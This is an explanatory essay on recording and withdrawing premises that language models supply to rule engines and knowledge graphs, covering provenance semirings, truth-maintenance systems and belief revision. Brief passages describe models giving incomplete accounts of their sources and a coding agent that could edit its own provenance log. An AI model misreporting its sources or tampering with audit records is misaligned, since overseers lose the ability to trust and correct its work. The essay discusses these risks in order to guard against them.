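A triple such as (drug B, blocks, enzyme E) cannot hold a source or a date. One solution is a *named graph*, which is a set of triples with a name. A program can put g1, g2 and g3 in a graph called "given" and m1, m2 and m3 in one called "supplied", then attach details such as the source and date to each graph's name. A single record then covers all the triples that one call to a model produced. But the raised level of A follows from triples in both graphs, so it belongs in neither. An engine that merges the graphs before applying its rules also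 loses the record of which triples the model supplied.

Another solution is to make statements about statements. RDF, the standard format for knowledge graphs on the web, offers a method called *reification*, which creates a new item to represent the triple. Four further triples identify the item as a statement and give its subject, relation and object, and the program can then attach a source to it. An extension called RDF-star is shorter:

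```
<< :DrugB :blocks :EnzymeE >> :status :modelSupplied .
```

With either method, describing a triple does not assert it, so a program can record that m1 came from a model without letting the rule engine use m1.

The World Wide Web Consortium, which publishes web standards, released a shared vocabulary for such records in 2013, called PROV. It has three basic classes: *entities* (things such as a triple or a document), *activities* (events that use or produce entities) and *agents* (people, organizations or programs responsible for them). Here is part of the record for m1, with the triple in a named graph:

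```
:batch17 { :DrugB :blocks :EnzymeE . }

:batch17  prov:wasGeneratedBy     :call17 .
:call17   prov:wasAssociatedWith  :modelX ;
          prov:used               :prompt17 , :leaflet3 .
```

PROV has a class for software agents but no term for "model-supplied", so each project has to define its own. If a program links the alert to m1, m2 and m3 using only PROV's derivation relation, `wasDerivedFrom`, a reader cannot tell whether the alert needs all three.

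### Provenance semirings

Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, developed an algebra that keeps this information. They noticed that database researchers in several separate fields had been doing the same calculation to track how many copies of a row a table contained, the conditions or random events under which a row was present, or which input rows contributed to a result. In each case, one operation combined rows that a query used together, and another combined alternative ways to get the same result.

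Green and colleagues write joint use as multiplication and alternatives as addition. The annotations must form a *commutative semiring*, a set with operations + and · and elements 0 and 1 that obey these laws:

- Order and grouping do not matter for + or for ·.
- a + 0 = a, a · 1 = a and a · 0 = 0.
- a · (b + c) = a · b + a · c.

These are familiar laws of arithmetic, and a semiring needs no subtraction or division. Green and colleagues prove that standard identities of database queries hold for annotated tables exactly when the annotations obey these laws. So if those identities make two versions of a query equivalent, both versions give the same provenance.

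To apply this to the drug example, give each of the six starting facts its own label as a variable. Rule r1 uses g1, g2, g3 and m1 together, and rule r2 uses g1, g2 and m2. Both yield a raised level of A, so we add the two products:

level = g1g2g3m1 + g1g2m2

Rule r3 uses the raised level together with m3, so we multiply by m3:

alert = (g1g2g3m1 + g1g2m2) · m3 = g1g2g3m1m3 + g1g2m2m3

Each product stands for one complete derivation of the alert. To see only what depends on the model, we set the given facts to 1:

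alert = m1m3 + m2m3

*Provenance for Aggregate Queries* (2011) explains the convention that 1 marks data that is always available and 0 marks absent data. Setting g1, g2 and g3 to 1 assumes that they are true without establishing it, which is reasonable in an audit of the model's contribution.

A flat list of sources would contain only m1, m2 and m3. Three quite different polynomials have that same list:

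| Polynomial | Premises the conclusion needs |
|---|---|
| m1m2m3 | All three |
| m1m3 + m2m3 | m3, and either m1 or m2 |
| m1 + m2 + m3 | Any one |

A pharmacist with time to check only one premise should check m3, because every derivation of the alert uses it. If m1 is false, the alert still has a derivation through m2. The flat list doesn't show either fact.

Green and colleagues show the same loss with two query results that both depend on rows x and y. Their polynomials are 2x² + xy and 2y² + xy, so the query can compute the first result from x alone and the second from y alone. If x is unreliable, the two results should be treated differently, but their lists of sources are identical. This mattered for ORCHESTRA, the system they had in mind, in which separate databases share data and each decides what to trust.

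Polynomials would also help a reader find the false link in the genealogy database. If the link from Anna to Ben has the variable a, then a appears in every product in the polynomials of the 99 false pairs that the engine derived from that link. A reader who notices one wrong pair can look up its polynomial and check a short list of links instead of the whole database.

### Shorter forms, loops and size

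The full polynomial often contains more than an audit needs. A coefficient, such as the 2 in 2x², counts different derivations from the same facts, and an exponent counts how often one derivation uses a fact. *Provenance Analysis for Logic and Games* (2019) describes the simpler forms left after dropping coefficients, then exponents, and then applying *absorption*, which removes any product that contains another product. *A DBMS-independent approach for capturing provenance polynomials through query rewriting* (2025) places the polynomials at the top of a similar hierarchy, with plain lineage further down. Its method records the polynomials by rewriting the query instead of changing the database software.

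Absorption is useful when a source of given facts later confirms something a model supplied. Suppose the hospital's drug database also states that B blocks E, and call this fact g4. With the given facts set to 1, the expression for the raised level becomes 1 + m1 + m2. Absorption reduces this to 1, because one derivation needs no model-supplied premise. The expression for the alert becomes m3, so the alert now depends on the model only for the safety margin.

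After absorption, the alert's polynomial lists the minimal sets of model-supplied premises that are enough to derive the alert. This list is called a label in some truth-maintenance systems, which we use in the next section to withdraw premises. Probabilities can also replace the variables in the full polynomial, as a later section explains.

With recursive rules, a fact may have infinitely many derivations. From "x is the same as y", an engine can derive "y is the same as x", then the original again, and so on. *Circuits and Formulas for Datalog over Semirings* (2025) notes that absorption solves this problem. A derivation that goes around a loop uses all the premises of a shorter one, so absorption removes its product, and only finitely many derivations matter.

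The polynomial can still be too long to write out. If a conclusion needs 20 intermediate facts, and each has two alternative premises, the expanded polynomial has 2²⁰ products, more than a million. The factored form contains the same information in 20 brackets, (a₁ + b₁)(a₂ + b₂)…(a₂₀ + b₂₀). A practical system therefore stores the factored form and expands only the part that somebody asks about.

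### Annotating rules as well as facts

People wrote the three rules in the drug example, but ARGOS and OpenIKLR let a model write rules. A polynomial over facts alone would not show that a model wrote a rule. If a model had written r3, the rule that turns a raised level into an alert, the alert's polynomial would still be m1m3 + m2m3.

A simple remedy is to add a condition to each rule, "this rule is in force", and treat the condition as another starting fact. The variable for the rule then appears in every derivation that uses it:

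alert = r1r3g1g2g3m1m3 + r2r3g1g2m2m3

Setting the given facts and the two given rules, r1 and r2, to 1 leaves r3m1m3 + r3m2m3, so the alert depends on the model's rule, r3, as much as on m3. Tracking which rules came from the model is even more important than tracking which facts did, because a false rule can apply to every patient in the database, whereas a false fact about one drug affects only the patients who take it.

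### Keeping hypotheses apart from certified facts

A system can record the origin of every premise and still let a model's statement become a fact, for example if it accepts any premise that scores above 0.9. *PAGR* forbids this. It gives each elementary statement one of three statuses:

- *Base*: admitted source evidence directly supports the statement.
- *Derived*: the statement follows from base facts by the system's rules, and has a derivation that a program can check.
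- *Hypothesis*: a language model or another learned component proposed the statement, and it has no such support.

A statement can move from hypothesis to one of the other two categories only through new evidence or a valid derivation, not through a model's score, prediction or assertion. In an example by Wang and Wu, a program derives that a research claim uses a certain method because the claim supports another claim that uses it. A learned model also rates a second method as a very good match. The system may suggest looking for the second method in the literature, but it may not state that the claim uses it.

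Wang and Wu then address the problem that most large databases of this kind need a language model to extract facts from text, so a ban on model assertions might leave no base facts. They distinguish two propositions. *Attestation* means that a passage states the fact, which anyone can check by rereading it. *Extraction* means that a model's output attributes the fact to the passage. An extractor may propose a fact along with its passage, but a separate policy has to confirm that the passage states the fact before it becomes a base fact.

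Their main result, the non-interference theorem, concerns what the system presents as certified. Let E be the base facts, T the rules, and Cl_T(E) the closure of E under T. Let θ stand for all the learned components together, including the language model, and R_θ(q) for the facts that the system presents as certified in reply to question q. Then

R_θ(q) ⊆ Cl_T(E) for every q and every θ

The proof follows the retrieval algorithm step by step. Learned components choose where the search begins, compute scores and rank the results, but they don't add facts to the certified set. The algorithm adds a fact only after checking that its derivation uses only admitted base facts as premises and applies only rules in T. Any fact that passes this check therefore lies in Cl_T(E), which depends on E and T but not on θ.

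Wang and Wu acknowledge that the guarantee is unsurprising, since the system outputs only facts it has checked. They value it because it holds for every θ, so an engineer can replace the language model without re-examining the guarantee. This would be impossible if a model's score could certify a fact. The check takes little computation, since the work grows in proportion to the length of the derivation, plus the work of looking up the sources.

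The certified facts are guaranteed to be true only if every base fact is correct and every rule is sound. Wang and Wu recommend measuring how often admitted facts are missing from the passages cited for them. This measurement would catch extraction errors but not errors in the sources.

The theorem also has a gap, because it prevents models from certifying facts during retrieval but not when facts enter the database. Wang and Wu allow the admission policy to use a second extractor and send disagreements elsewhere for review. That extractor may well be a language model, but θ does not include it, and replacing it can change E and therefore what the system certifies. The same applies to T if a model wrote the rules.

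*PAGR* is a theoretical design with no experiments, but the drug example shows its likely drawback. All three model-supplied premises are hypotheses, so the certified closure does not contain the alert. Equivalently, the polynomial evaluates to 0 when m1, m2 and m3 are set to 0. The doctor gets no certified warning unless somebody finds sources for m3 and for either m1 or m2. A hospital would probably want to show the alert anyway, marked as a hypothesis, and *PAGR* permits this. But its polynomials have variables only for certified base facts, so the designers would have to extend them to show which hypotheses the alert depends on.

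### Existing systems and where their labels fail

*NeSy-RAG* (Gann and Gertz, 2026) tracks where facts and rules came from by dividing the program into modules. A language model can write a separate Prolog module for each retrieved passage. When Prolog answers a question, its trace shows which module each fact and rule came from, and so which passage the model was reading when it wrote them. The trace does not establish that the passage states them. If the model invents a rule while reading passage 12, the trace still attributes the rule to passage 12, so the model's own premise looks like one taken from the passage. Detecting this would require the attestation check that Wang and Wu propose.

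*ABDA-NL* lets only the user apply a new rule. The user describes the rule in English, the model proposes a formal version, and a program rejects that version if it is malformed or refers to unknown symbols. A second model comments on possible mismatches, and the user sees the rule both as a sentence and in symbols before applying it. For answers based on documents, the server compares every quotation with the exact passages it gave the model. A failed draft goes back once for correction, and if the second draft fails too, the user sees a short notice instead of an answer.

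The weak point is that *ABDA-NL* treats the new rule, once approved, exactly like one that a person wrote. If the rule later proves wrong, it would help to know that a model drafted it and a user approved it, perhaps in a few seconds. The approver may not even be a person, because AI agents can connect to the tool and apply proposals themselves. A good record would therefore keep the drafter and the approver in separate fields.

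*From Argumentation to Labeled Logic Program for LLM Verification* (Galitsky, 2026) attaches labels to facts and rules and keeps track of them throughout the reasoning. A label can hold the source, time, role in the argument and probability of a fact or rule. For example, a claim from a model might have the source "LLM" and a confidence between 0.6 and 0.8. When the system applies a rule, it combines the rule's label with the labels of the facts used. If a statement can be derived in more than one way, the system merges the labels from those derivations. Combining and merging play the same roles as multiplication and addition in a semiring.

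Galitsky tested whether the labels help detect false claims in a model's answers. The table compares F1 scores for ordinary logic programs and the full system, which also gives more weight to the main claims of a text.

| Dataset | Ordinary logic program | Full labelled system |
|---|---|---|
| General questions | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| Medical questions | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Everyday inferences | 0.58 | 0.69 |
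| Clinical stories | 0.39 | 0.33 |

The first three results are weaker than they look. Galitsky created the false claims by adding randomly chosen details that did not fit, and these are probably easier to detect than a model's own plausible mistakes. Only about 20 of the 1,000 items in each dataset contained a false claim, so a few cases could change the scores considerably. On the clinical stories, which he designed to be difficult, the full system did worse than the ordinary program. The experiments also varied several parts of the system at once, so they do not isolate the effect of recording the source.

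### Whether a model can label its own additions

The easiest way to separate given from supplied premises is to ask the model. *Audit-of-Understanding* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and colleagues, 2025) does this in three steps. First, the model lists the assumptions a question requires, without answering it, and each assumption gets the label "given", "inferred" or "missing". A validator (in the experiments, a language model with a different prompt) then decides whether the question supports each assumption, and its decision overrides the first label. Finally, the model answers using only the supported assumptions, or gives a conditional answer if an essential one is missing.

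With Mistral-7B, a small model, the method scored 48%, 64% and 74% on three sets of mathematical word problems, which was 4% to 8% better than ordinary written reasoning. Gains were marginal with Phi-3.5, a stronger small model. Abdaljalil and colleagues also report larger gains, up to 45%, over majority voting among 20 answers. Voting often did worse than a single answer in these experiments, although it usually helps, so it may have been a poor baseline. The experiments measured only whether final answers were right, so they don't show how accurate the labels were.

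Abdaljalil and colleagues also prove that no unsupported premise can affect the answer if the validator is perfect. The proof assumes that the answer depends only on the question and the supported assumptions. But the actual prompt also includes the rejected assumptions, with an instruction not to use them. Nothing prevents the model from using one anyway, or from relying on an assumption it never listed. A solver does provide this guarantee, because it cannot use a premise that is absent from its input.

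Models often give incomplete accounts of their sources, even when the sources are in the prompt. Lin and colleagues had three models answer questions about documents and then name the sentences that supported their answers. To test each list, they asked the question again with only those sentences as the text. This reproduced the answer in 65% of cases for GPT-4o-mini, 74% for GPT-4o and 53% for Gemini 2 Flash. These are older models, and current ones may do better. When the answer was not reproduced, the named sentences may still have been relevant, since the list may have left out just one that the answer needed.

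Lin and colleagues' own method, BLIP, removes parts of the text and asks the question again until removing any further sentence would change the answer, rather than relying on the model's account. Removing sentences one at a time from the whole text took more than two hours per document on one dataset, so BLIP first discards large blocks that seem irrelevant, which brings the computation close to that of the original question. The remaining sentences always reproduce the answer, but they may not explain it usefully. For example, if the question asks for the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, keeping 3 alone gives the right answer.

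A more serious limitation is that BLIP can miss premises the model supplies. In the *Walden* example, a language model would silently assume that Harry is a person. When BLIP repeats the question with fewer sentences, the model makes the same assumption, so the test succeeds and the missing premise never appears in the result. BLIP finds enough text for that model to give the answer, but a solver may need more to prove it.

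A similar experiment could reveal some of the model's contributions. If the model gives the same answer after the program removes the whole text, the answer probably came from the model's general knowledge or a guess. But a changed answer would not prove that the text was sufficient, as the Harry example shows.

A more basic reason for doubt is that even an honest model cannot label an addition it has not detected, such as the unstated readings that GPT-6 Astra chose for ambiguous formal statements. Abdaljalil and colleagues list as a limitation their method's need for a model that can judge which of its assumptions have support.

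A log written by the surrounding software avoids this problem because the model doesn't have to identify its own assumptions. The program loads the given premises from a database before it calls the model, then marks everything the model returns as model-supplied by default. It removes the mark from a premise only if it finds an exact match in a given source. "Harry is a person" therefore gets the mark whether or not the model labels it as an assumption.

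The log is less useful when a model translates a whole text, because then every formal premise comes from the model. The log would mark all the hypotheses of the theorem about continuous functions as model-supplied, including "f is continuous", which the textbook does state. Somebody has to compare the translation with the text to separate stated hypotheses like this one from added ones like "K is nonempty". A model's list of the premises it added can help, but it tends to leave some out, whereas the log tends to mark too many. Starting with the log and removing marks only after a check is safer, because an unnecessary mark takes a reviewer some time, but a missing one can hide a false premise.

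A log also shows only which call produced a statement, not why the model produced it. If the model's output attributes m1 to a pharmacology textbook, that attribution is another model-supplied statement and needs its own check. The log is reliable only if the model cannot change it. A coding agent that can edit every file in a project could alter the log along with the premises, so the program should store the log where the agent cannot write to it.

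## Withdrawing a premise and the conclusions that depend on it

A record of where premises came from is most useful when one of them turns out to be false. Suppose the hospital in the drug example buys a better drug database, and an entry in it shows that drug B does not block enzyme E. This refutes m1, and the program must determine what else to withdraw. If it keeps everything it derived, some conclusions may have no support left. If it deletes everything it derived using m1, it also deletes the alert, even though m2 and m3 still imply the alert.

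The simplest correct method is to delete m1 and recompute the closure from the remaining facts. This takes little time for six facts, but a lot when the database is large, premises change often, or a derivation includes slow steps such as calls to a language model. A *truth-maintenance system* stores the reasons for each conclusion, so it can reach the same result by revisiting only the conclusions that the change affects.

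### Doyle's system: nodes that are in or out

The computer scientist Jon Doyle published an early and influential design in *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979). De Kleer (1986) summarizes Doyle's design in *An Assumption-based TMS* before proposing an alternative. Doyle's system works alongside a reasoning program, such as a rule engine, that makes the inferences and reports each one. The system then tracks which facts currently have support.

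Each fact gets a *node*, which is *in* if the fact has support and *out* if it does not. Out does not mean false. If nothing supports "B blocks E", its node is out, but the program needs a separate reason to conclude that B does not block E.

Each inference becomes a *justification* with two lists. It is valid if every node on its in-list is in and every node on its out-list is out, and a node is in if it has at least one valid justification. The out-list allows a program to accept something by default. For example, we can justify m1 with an empty in-list and an out-list that contains only "m1 is refuted". Then m1 stays in until something supports the refutation. If we treat m2 and m3 the same way, the three rules of the drug example supply the other justifications:

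- g1, g2, g3 and m1 justify the raised level of drug A.
- g1, g2 and m2 also justify the raised level.
- The raised level and m3 justify the alert.

The raised level has two valid justifications, and the system selects one as its current support, say the one through m1. When the new database arrives, the system relabels the nodes:

1. "m1 is refuted" comes in, so m1 loses its only justification and goes out.
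2. The current support for the raised level fails. The system finds the valid justification through m2 and keeps the raised level in.
3. The alert's justification is still valid, so the alert stays in.

If the database later refutes m3 as well, the alert goes out, because its only justification needs m3. The raised level stays in.

Relabelling has to exclude circular support. An earlier section described how a model might cite a patient's raised level as evidence for m1 when the program had derived the raised level from m1. If each justifies the other and nothing else supports either, both justifications look valid as long as both nodes are in. A program that deletes a fact only when its last justification fails would therefore keep both. Doyle's system marks both nodes out because it requires the support for every node to start outside such a loop.

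### The search for a culprit

The database identified the false premise, but evidence often shows only that something is wrong. Suppose m1, m2 and m3 are all in, as they were at the start, and the hospital's pharmacists have reviewed this patient's drugs and recorded that no alert is warranted. The alert now contradicts a given premise. Doyle's system traces the alert's current support back to m1 and m3, the premises it accepts only by default. This method, called *dependency-directed backtracking*, has the advantage of ignoring the rest of the database.

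The system then selects one of these premises as the culprit and adds a justification for its refutation. If it selects m1, the new justification keeps m1 refuted as long as m3 is in. But the system can still support the raised level with m2, so the alert stays in and the contradiction remains. In the next round, the candidates are m2 and m3. If the system selects m2, it will have withdrawn two premises when withdrawing m3 alone would have been enough.

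Logic alone doesn't determine which of the premises behind a contradiction the system should withdraw. The database is consistent whichever one it selects, so a bad choice is hard to notice. If designers enter given facts as fixed and the model's premises as defaults, the system resolves every contradiction by withdrawing one of the model's premises, even when a mistake in the pharmacists' note caused the contradiction.

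### De Kleer's system: labels instead of a single state

De Kleer wanted to diagnose faults in electronic circuits, which requires a program to compare several incompatible explanations, but Doyle's system can hold only one consistent set of beliefs at a time. De Kleer's alternative, the assumption-based truth-maintenance system, stores each conclusion with the sets of assumptions that are enough to derive it.

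He calls any set of assumptions an *environment*, and the list of environments attached to a conclusion its *label*. The system keeps four things true of every label:

- *Sound*: the conclusion follows from each environment in the label.
- *Consistent*: no environment in the label leads to a contradiction.
- *Complete*: if the conclusion follows from some consistent environment, that environment contains one in the label.
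- *Minimal*: no environment in the label contains another.

A conclusion holds under a given set of assumptions if the set is consistent and contains every assumption in at least one environment in the conclusion's label. The program can check this without running any rules.

When the engine reports an inference, the system merges every possible combination of one environment from each input's label. It adds the results to the environments from the conclusion's other justifications, then deletes any that are contradictory or that contain another environment. If the label has changed, the system updates everything derived from that conclusion. The process must end because there are finitely many assumptions.

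In the drug example, the given facts need no assumptions, so they contribute an empty environment. Rule r1 gives the raised level the environment {m1}, and r2 gives it {m2}. Rule r3 merges each of these with {m3}, so the alert's label is

{m1, m3}, {m2, m3}

This is the same list that the alert's provenance polynomial gives after absorption.

Nothing needed deleting here. De Kleer has an example in which two of four combinations have to go. The equation x + y = 1 has the label {A, B}, {B, C, D}, and x = 1 has the label {A, C}, {D, E}. The system already knows that A, B and E contradict one another. Together the two equations imply y = 0, whose label comes from these combinations:

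| From x + y = 1 | From x = 1 | Merged environment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | {A, C} | {A, B, C} | Kept |
| {A, B} | {D, E} | {A, B, D, E} | Deleted, because it contains {A, B, E} |
| {B, C, D} | {A, C} | {A, B, C, D} | Deleted, because it contains {A, B, C} |
| {B, C, D} | {D, E} | {B, C, D, E} | Kept |

### Nogoods and the refuted premise

A set of assumptions that leads to a contradiction, such as {A, B, E}, is called a *nogood*. The system removes every nogood, and every environment that contains one, from all labels. When the database refutes m1, the set {m1} becomes a nogood, and later {m3} does too.

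| Event | Label of the raised level | Label of the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Start | {m1}, {m2} | {m1, m3}, {m2, m3} |
| The database refutes m1 | {m2} | {m2, m3} |
| The database also refutes m3 | {m2} | Empty |

The alert remains when m1 is withdrawn because m2 and m3 still support it, but it no longer holds when m3 is withdrawn. An empty label means only that no consistent set of assumptions yields the alert, not that the drug combination is safe. A doctor who has already acted on the alert needs to know that the program has withdrawn it.

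Nogoods also let the system record a contradiction without arbitrarily choosing which premise to reject. If the pharmacists' note contradicts the alert, then {m1, m3} and {m2, m3} are both nogoods. If the note and the other given premises are right, either m3 is false or m1 and m2 both are. The alert's label becomes empty, but the system has not rejected any single premise, and conclusions that depend on only one of them keep their support.

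*The Computational Complexity of Assumption-Based Truth Maintenance Systems* (Provan, 1988) illustrates this with a circuit of three multipliers and two adders, each assumed to work. One output reads 10 when it should read 12. The assumptions that the two multipliers and the adder producing this output work form a nogood, since at least one of these components must be faulty. The five components have 32 combinations of working and faulty states, and measurements at other points in the circuit narrow down which remain possible.

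A nogood is hard to remove. If the database's entry on drug B turns out to be a misprint, the program must restore {m1, m3} to the alert's label. De Kleer warns that removing a nogood can require restoring more specific nogoods that it had replaced, and may affect every label in the system. If an inference might need to be withdrawn, he recommends adding an extra assumption to its justification, so that the program can later withdraw the inference by contradicting that assumption.

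The same technique works for the refutation. If d stands for the assumption that the new database is right about drug B, the system can record the nogood {m1, d} instead of {m1}. The alert then keeps both environments in its label, and a pharmacist can compare the conclusions reached with and without trusting the entry.

### Why labels can grow exponentially

With n assumptions there are 2ⁿ possible environments. Three assumptions give eight environments, and the alert follows from three of those eight before any refutation. The label leaves out any environment that only adds assumptions to a smaller one in the label, but it can still be large. With 20 assumptions, it can contain up to 184,756 environments of ten assumptions each, since none of these contains another.

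Provan proves that computing labels takes time exponential in the number of assumptions for almost all Boolean expressions. By contrast, a program can check in linear time whether a set of Horn rules is consistent. Testing one set of assumptions is therefore fast, but listing every minimal set that works may be infeasible. Provan concludes that even moderately large problems are infeasible unless someone restructures them. De Kleer considers his system practical with 1,000 assumptions, because contradictions usually appear in small sets of assumptions and each one rules out a great many other sets.

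These positions are compatible, since the rules that people write for real problems are not typical of all Boolean expressions. For model-supplied premises, the difficulty of computing labels depends largely on how many premises there are. OpenIKLR, when asked for a minimal set, added fewer than two premises per problem on average, so its labels would be tiny. Labels are much harder to compute for a knowledge graph with thousands of model-supplied facts and a transitive relation, because there may be a huge number of paths between two distant nodes. For such a graph, a program could store ordinary justifications for everything and compute a label only when somebody wants to audit a particular conclusion.

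### Should a reasoner keep its reasons?

Both systems are built on the assumption that an agent should drop a belief when it loses its last reason for it. In epistemology this is the *foundations theory*. *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1992) describes it as the view that a rational agent holds a belief if and only if it has a satisfactory reason for it. In the rival *coherence theory*, what matters is how well beliefs fit together, so an agent does not have to remember where they came from.

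The most influential formal theory of belief change fits the coherence view. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published it in 1985, and it is known as AGM after their initials. It represents what an agent believes as a *belief set*, which contains everything that follows from its members. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) describes the theory's three operations: *expansion* adds a belief, *contraction* removes one, and *revision* adds one while removing whatever conflicts with it. Each operation is meant to change the belief set as little as possible.

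Almeida and Casals adapt an example in which someone believes that John was born in Portugal, that Pedro was born in Massaguassú, and that the two are compatriots, and infers that Massaguassú is in Portugal. The person then learns that Massaguassú is in Brazil and must give up at least one belief, but logic does not determine which. AGM decides using an order of preference among beliefs, but Almeida and Casals observe that the theory offers little guidance on how to obtain this order. They add that exact revision is intractable in the worst case.

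A belief set does not distinguish premises from conclusions, so in the drug example the alert and m3 are just two of its members. A contraction that removes m3 and keeps the alert can satisfy all of AGM's basic postulates, because the alert does not entail m3. Nothing in the set shows that the alert has lost its only support.

One postulate, called *recovery*, shows the difference clearly. It requires that removing a belief and then adding it back restores the original belief set. Suppose the program removes the belief that the patient has a raised level of A, and gives up m1 and m2 to do so. Then a blood test shows that the level is raised. Under recovery, the program must restore the beliefs that B blocks E and that B slows the excretion of A, even though the patient may have taken too many tablets instead. A truth-maintenance system would record the blood test as a new justification for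 the raised level and leave m1 and m2 out.

In *Change in View* (1986), the philosopher Gilbert Harman gave the best-known argument against keeping reasons. He argued that people rarely keep track of why they came to believe something, and that trying to would clutter their minds. If the foundations theory were right, he argued, most of their beliefs would therefore be unjustified. Psychologists have also shown that people keep poor track of their reasons. In one well-known type of experiment, participants received scores on a task and many went on believing they were good or bad at it even after learning that the scores were invented.

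Pollock and Gillies, in *Belief Revision and Epistemology*, argue instead that a workable account must include the arguments that support beliefs, not only the beliefs and the logical relations between them. *On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision* gives a proof that the two theories are mathematically equivalent. This weakens the claim that one theory can describe revisions that the other cannot, but a practical difference remains. An AGM program will drop the alert along with m3 only if somebody supplies an order of preference that leads to this result, and the obvious way to construct one is to look up what the alert depends on.

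Keeping reasons suits model-supplied premises better than relying on coherence does. Harman's argument depends on the limits of human memory, but a program can easily store millions of justifications. Harman also accepted that people should give up a belief once they positively believe that their reasons for it are no good. A program can follow this rule only if it has a record of those reasons. Coherence is also a poor test of a premise that a solver has already used, because the conclusions derived from a false premise all agree with it. The coherence approach is still useful when no record exists, or when several withdrawals would each remove a contradiction and someone must choose among them.

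*Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents* (Park, 2026) describes Kumiho, a commercial memory system that combines the two approaches. Kumiho applies AGM's basic postulates to stored statements rather than to all their consequences, and rejects the recovery postulate. It also records which conclusions depend on which statements. If a client who preferred warm colours now prefers cool ones, Kumiho replaces the old statement and flags the design decisions that relied on it for review. It passed all 49 of its designer's tests of the postulates.

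Those postulates govern how beliefs change, but they cannot establish that a stored statement was true to begin with. Park claims that Kumiho's memory contains no fabricated information, but a language model writes hypothetical future scenarios that the system indexes alongside each memory.

### Can a language model withdraw a premise by itself?

If a language model could reliably withdraw a premise and the conclusions that depend on it when asked, nobody would need a separate system to do it. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) tested ten open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They gave each model some evidence and a question. After the model answered, they withdrew part of the evidence and asked again.

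Their simplest task is to choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. In one example, A scores 7, B scores 9 and C scores 5, and B has priority, so the answer is B. When the researchers withdraw "B has priority", the answer is still B, because B also has the highest score. In other cases, somebody else has the highest score, so withdrawing the premise should change the answer.

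All the models answered the first question correctly. After the withdrawal, they were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should change, but only 46.7% of the time when it should stay the same. The table shows average accuracy on this task and three others, first when the models answered directly and then when they wrote brief reasoning.

| Task | Answer should stay | Answer should change |
|---|---|---|
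| Choosing a candidate | 46.7% → 74.5% | 93.1% → 91.8% |
| bAbI (keeping track of events in short stories) | 64.5% → 79.8% | 56.4% → 80.1% |
| FOLIO (logic problems) | 30.9% → 53.5% | 81.3% → 80.9% |
| ProofWriter (rule-based problems) | 28.6% → 41.2% | 42.3% → 58.4% |

The candidate task provides the clearest evidence because the models had made no mistakes before the withdrawal. On FOLIO and ProofWriter, they got only 63.1% and 52.7% right at the start, so the difficulty of the problems partly explains the low scores there.

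Reasoning aloud helped on every task but left many errors. The written reasoning shows that when a candidate lost priority, some models excluded it altogether and chose between the other two. They confused withdrawing a reason for a conclusion with rejecting the conclusion, which Doyle's system distinguishes as out and false. In the drug example, a model that made this mistake would cancel the alert when the database refuted m1, even though m2 and m3 still supported the alert.

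Direct instructions had little effect. When Park and colleagues told five of the models to review the remaining evidence, accuracy on answers that should stay the same rose by an average of 3.2 percentage points. A general request to be accurate raised it by 1.4 points.

Fine-tuning on examples of the same task worked much better. It raised accuracy on cases where the answer should stay the same by 31.5 to 53.2 points, depending on the task. Qwen3-14B went from 17.1% to 99.8% at choosing candidates. But models trained only on that task improved by just 6.0 points on FOLIO, 2.0 on ProofWriter and 5.8 on bAbI, and Llama 3.1 8B got 10.8 points worse on FOLIO. The training may therefore have taught the models to handle one type of question rather than to reassess evidence in general.

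The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. Before any fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B was right in 91.1% of the candidate cases where the answer should stay, far ahead of the larger Qwen3-14B. The test included none of the strongest current models, so the 46.7% doesn't indicate how well they would do. It does show that a model can answer the original question perfectly and still fail when a premise is withdrawn, so developers need to test withdrawal separately.

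### What happens when the record is incomplete

A truth-maintenance system avoids this mistake only if it has an accurate record of what supports what. *AutoResearch* (Kumar, Lagun and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of errors in that record. Its Transactional Research Ledger tracks research by AI agents, including their experiments, their claims and the sentences in the resulting manuscript. When somebody rejects a piece of evidence, the ledger identifies the claims that have lost their support and blocks the sentences that rely on them. It applies all the changes together or none of them, so a crash cannot leave the record half updated.

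For each claim, the ledger stores the sets of evidence that are sufficient to support it, which Kumar and colleagues say correspond to the labels in de Kleer's system. It can also store premises that the claim always needs. When the record was complete, the ledger withdrew exactly the right claims in all 815 simulated changes. A version that treated every link as independent support found only 20.5% of the claims that should have been withdrawn. Another method, which flagged everything downstream of the rejected evidence, found all the invalid claims but also flagged 30.3% of the claims that still had another sufficient set of evidence.

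Kumar and colleagues then damaged the record in three ways. The drug example shows why each is harmful. In that example, m4 is an unrelated premise supplied by the model, such as "A is sold as a tablet".

| Error in the record | Alert's label in the record | When m3 turns out to be false |
|---|---|---|
| None | {m1, m3}, {m2, m3} | The alert goes |
| The link to m3 is missing | {m1}, {m2} | The alert wrongly stays |
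| Joint premises appear as alternatives | {m1}, {m2}, {m3} | The alert wrongly stays |
| A spurious link adds m4 as support | {m1, m3}, {m2, m3}, {m4} | The alert wrongly stays |

When 5% of the true links were missing, 17.2% of the manuscript sentences that should have been blocked stayed admissible. When 10% were missing, 24.2% stayed admissible. Recording all joint premises as alternatives left 57.1% of these sentences admissible, even with no links missing. Spurious links left 23.4% admissible at a rate of 10% and 61.2% at a rate of 30%.

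Small gaps do so much damage because a conclusion usually depends on several links. If each link has a 5% chance of being missing, a conclusion that needs four links has a 19% chance of lacking at least one. A missing link does not always matter, since the conclusion may lose its support another way, but 17.2% is about what we would expect for chains of this length.

Kumar and colleagues generated the claims and links behind all these figures with a program, and the percentages depend on the mixture of claims they chose. They also ran 13 real corrections from nine scientific software projects through the ledger, which flagged the outdated statement every time. But the developers wrote the links for those cases, so the test does not measure how many links a real AI agent would leave out.

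The share could well exceed 5%, since models often give incomplete accounts of their sources, as Lin and colleagues found with older models.

### The premise that nobody recorded

A truth-maintenance system withdraws conclusions by following links from the failed premise. If the premise is not in the record, there are no links to follow. Suppose a model wrote m2, that B slows the excretion of A, without recording its assumption that the patient's kidneys work normally. A test then shows that they do not. The program can store the test result, but no link connects it to m2, so the alert stays. A consistency check would not detect the problem either, because the record contains no contradiction. In one of Kumar and colleagues' simulations, the ledger showed that no invalid sentences had escaped, while the true share that escaped equalled the share of unregistered dependencies.

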